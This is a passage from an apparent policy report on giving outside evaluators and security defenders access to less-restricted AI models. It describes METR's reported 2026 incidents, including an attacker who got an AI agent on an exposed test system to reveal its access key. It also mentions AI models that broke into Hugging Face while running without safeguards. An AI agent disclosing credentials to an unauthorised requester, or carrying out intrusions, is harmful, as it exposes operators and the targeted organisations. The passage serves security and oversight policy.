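Every evaluator with an unrestricted model is another person who could misuse it or lose control of it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack. An honest evaluator could still leak a list of prompts that defeat the filters. Deeper access adds the risk of theft. Outsiders can work out part of a model's design from its word probabilities, and white-box access might let them reconstruct some of the weights. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

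Attackers have already tried to break into an evaluator's systems. In an August report, METR (2026) described two security incidents. In March, someone found a researcher's publicly accessible test system, whose login check had silently failed, and asked the AI agent running on it to reveal its access key. The attacker used the key to run public models for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in credits. METR didn't notice at first because its own tests use enormous amounts of computing and often produce strange errors.

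The attackers in May may have wanted access to frontier models. They used AI agents to help probe METR's public systems and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, a bug exposed a database of unpublished results through METR's website, including some sensitive model data that should not have been there. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes that the attackers never discovered it and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

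The stolen March key worked only for public models. If it had worked for a model without safeguards, the thief would have had access to that model for three weeks. METR stores keys to such models behind stricter barriers, and since the theft it has hired a security lead and set up monitoring for unusual use. Smaller evaluators may not be able to afford these measures.

These risks are a stronger argument against handing over the weights than against giving access. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can log every request, limit spending and cancel a stolen key, but it has no way to disable a stolen copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that even some white-box tests can run through an interface that never releases the weights. They also recommend accounts that expire automatically and, for the most sensitive documents, supervised reading rooms on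 the developer's premises.

However, if everything stays on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read the test questions and train its next model on them, which would make a good score much less meaningful. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that access arrangements therefore have to protect both sides' secrets. One technical option is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which the two sides can run a test without seeing each other's data. Enclaves are still cumbersome, and current ones need everyone involved to be online at the same time.

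Supervision also takes up scarce staff time, since someone has to set up the access, watch for misuse and answer questions, often in the weeks before a release. Shared standards and a single contact person can reduce this work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits may outweigh all these drawbacks, since companies often arrange outside tests when the law doesn't require it. That shows companies find the access they already give worthwhile, but it is little evidence of whether they would gain from giving more.

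### When safeguards block the defenders

Outside security defenders, like evaluators, can have a legitimate need for a less restricted model. When Hugging Face's defenders were dealing with the July intrusion, a commercial model's safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model instead. A filter's decision depends mainly on the text it receives, and someone investigating an attack has to submit the attacker's code and ask how it works, much as an attacker might.

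In this case the restriction hindered only the defenders. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running without their production filters, while the people trying to stop them were using a public product with all its safeguards. Open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability, so a defender who falls back on one may also have a weaker tool than the attacker. A company without the staff or hardware to run an open model would be even worse off.

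One remedy is to give vetted defenders a version with fewer cyber safeguards. METR notes that some models already come with customer identity checks. The risks are the same as with evaluators, since a criminal could pose as a security firm or steal a real firm's key. But there are far more companies to defend than evaluators to vet. The developer would also have to approve defenders before an attack, because a company under attack needs access within hours, whereas an evaluator can spend weeks negotiating it.
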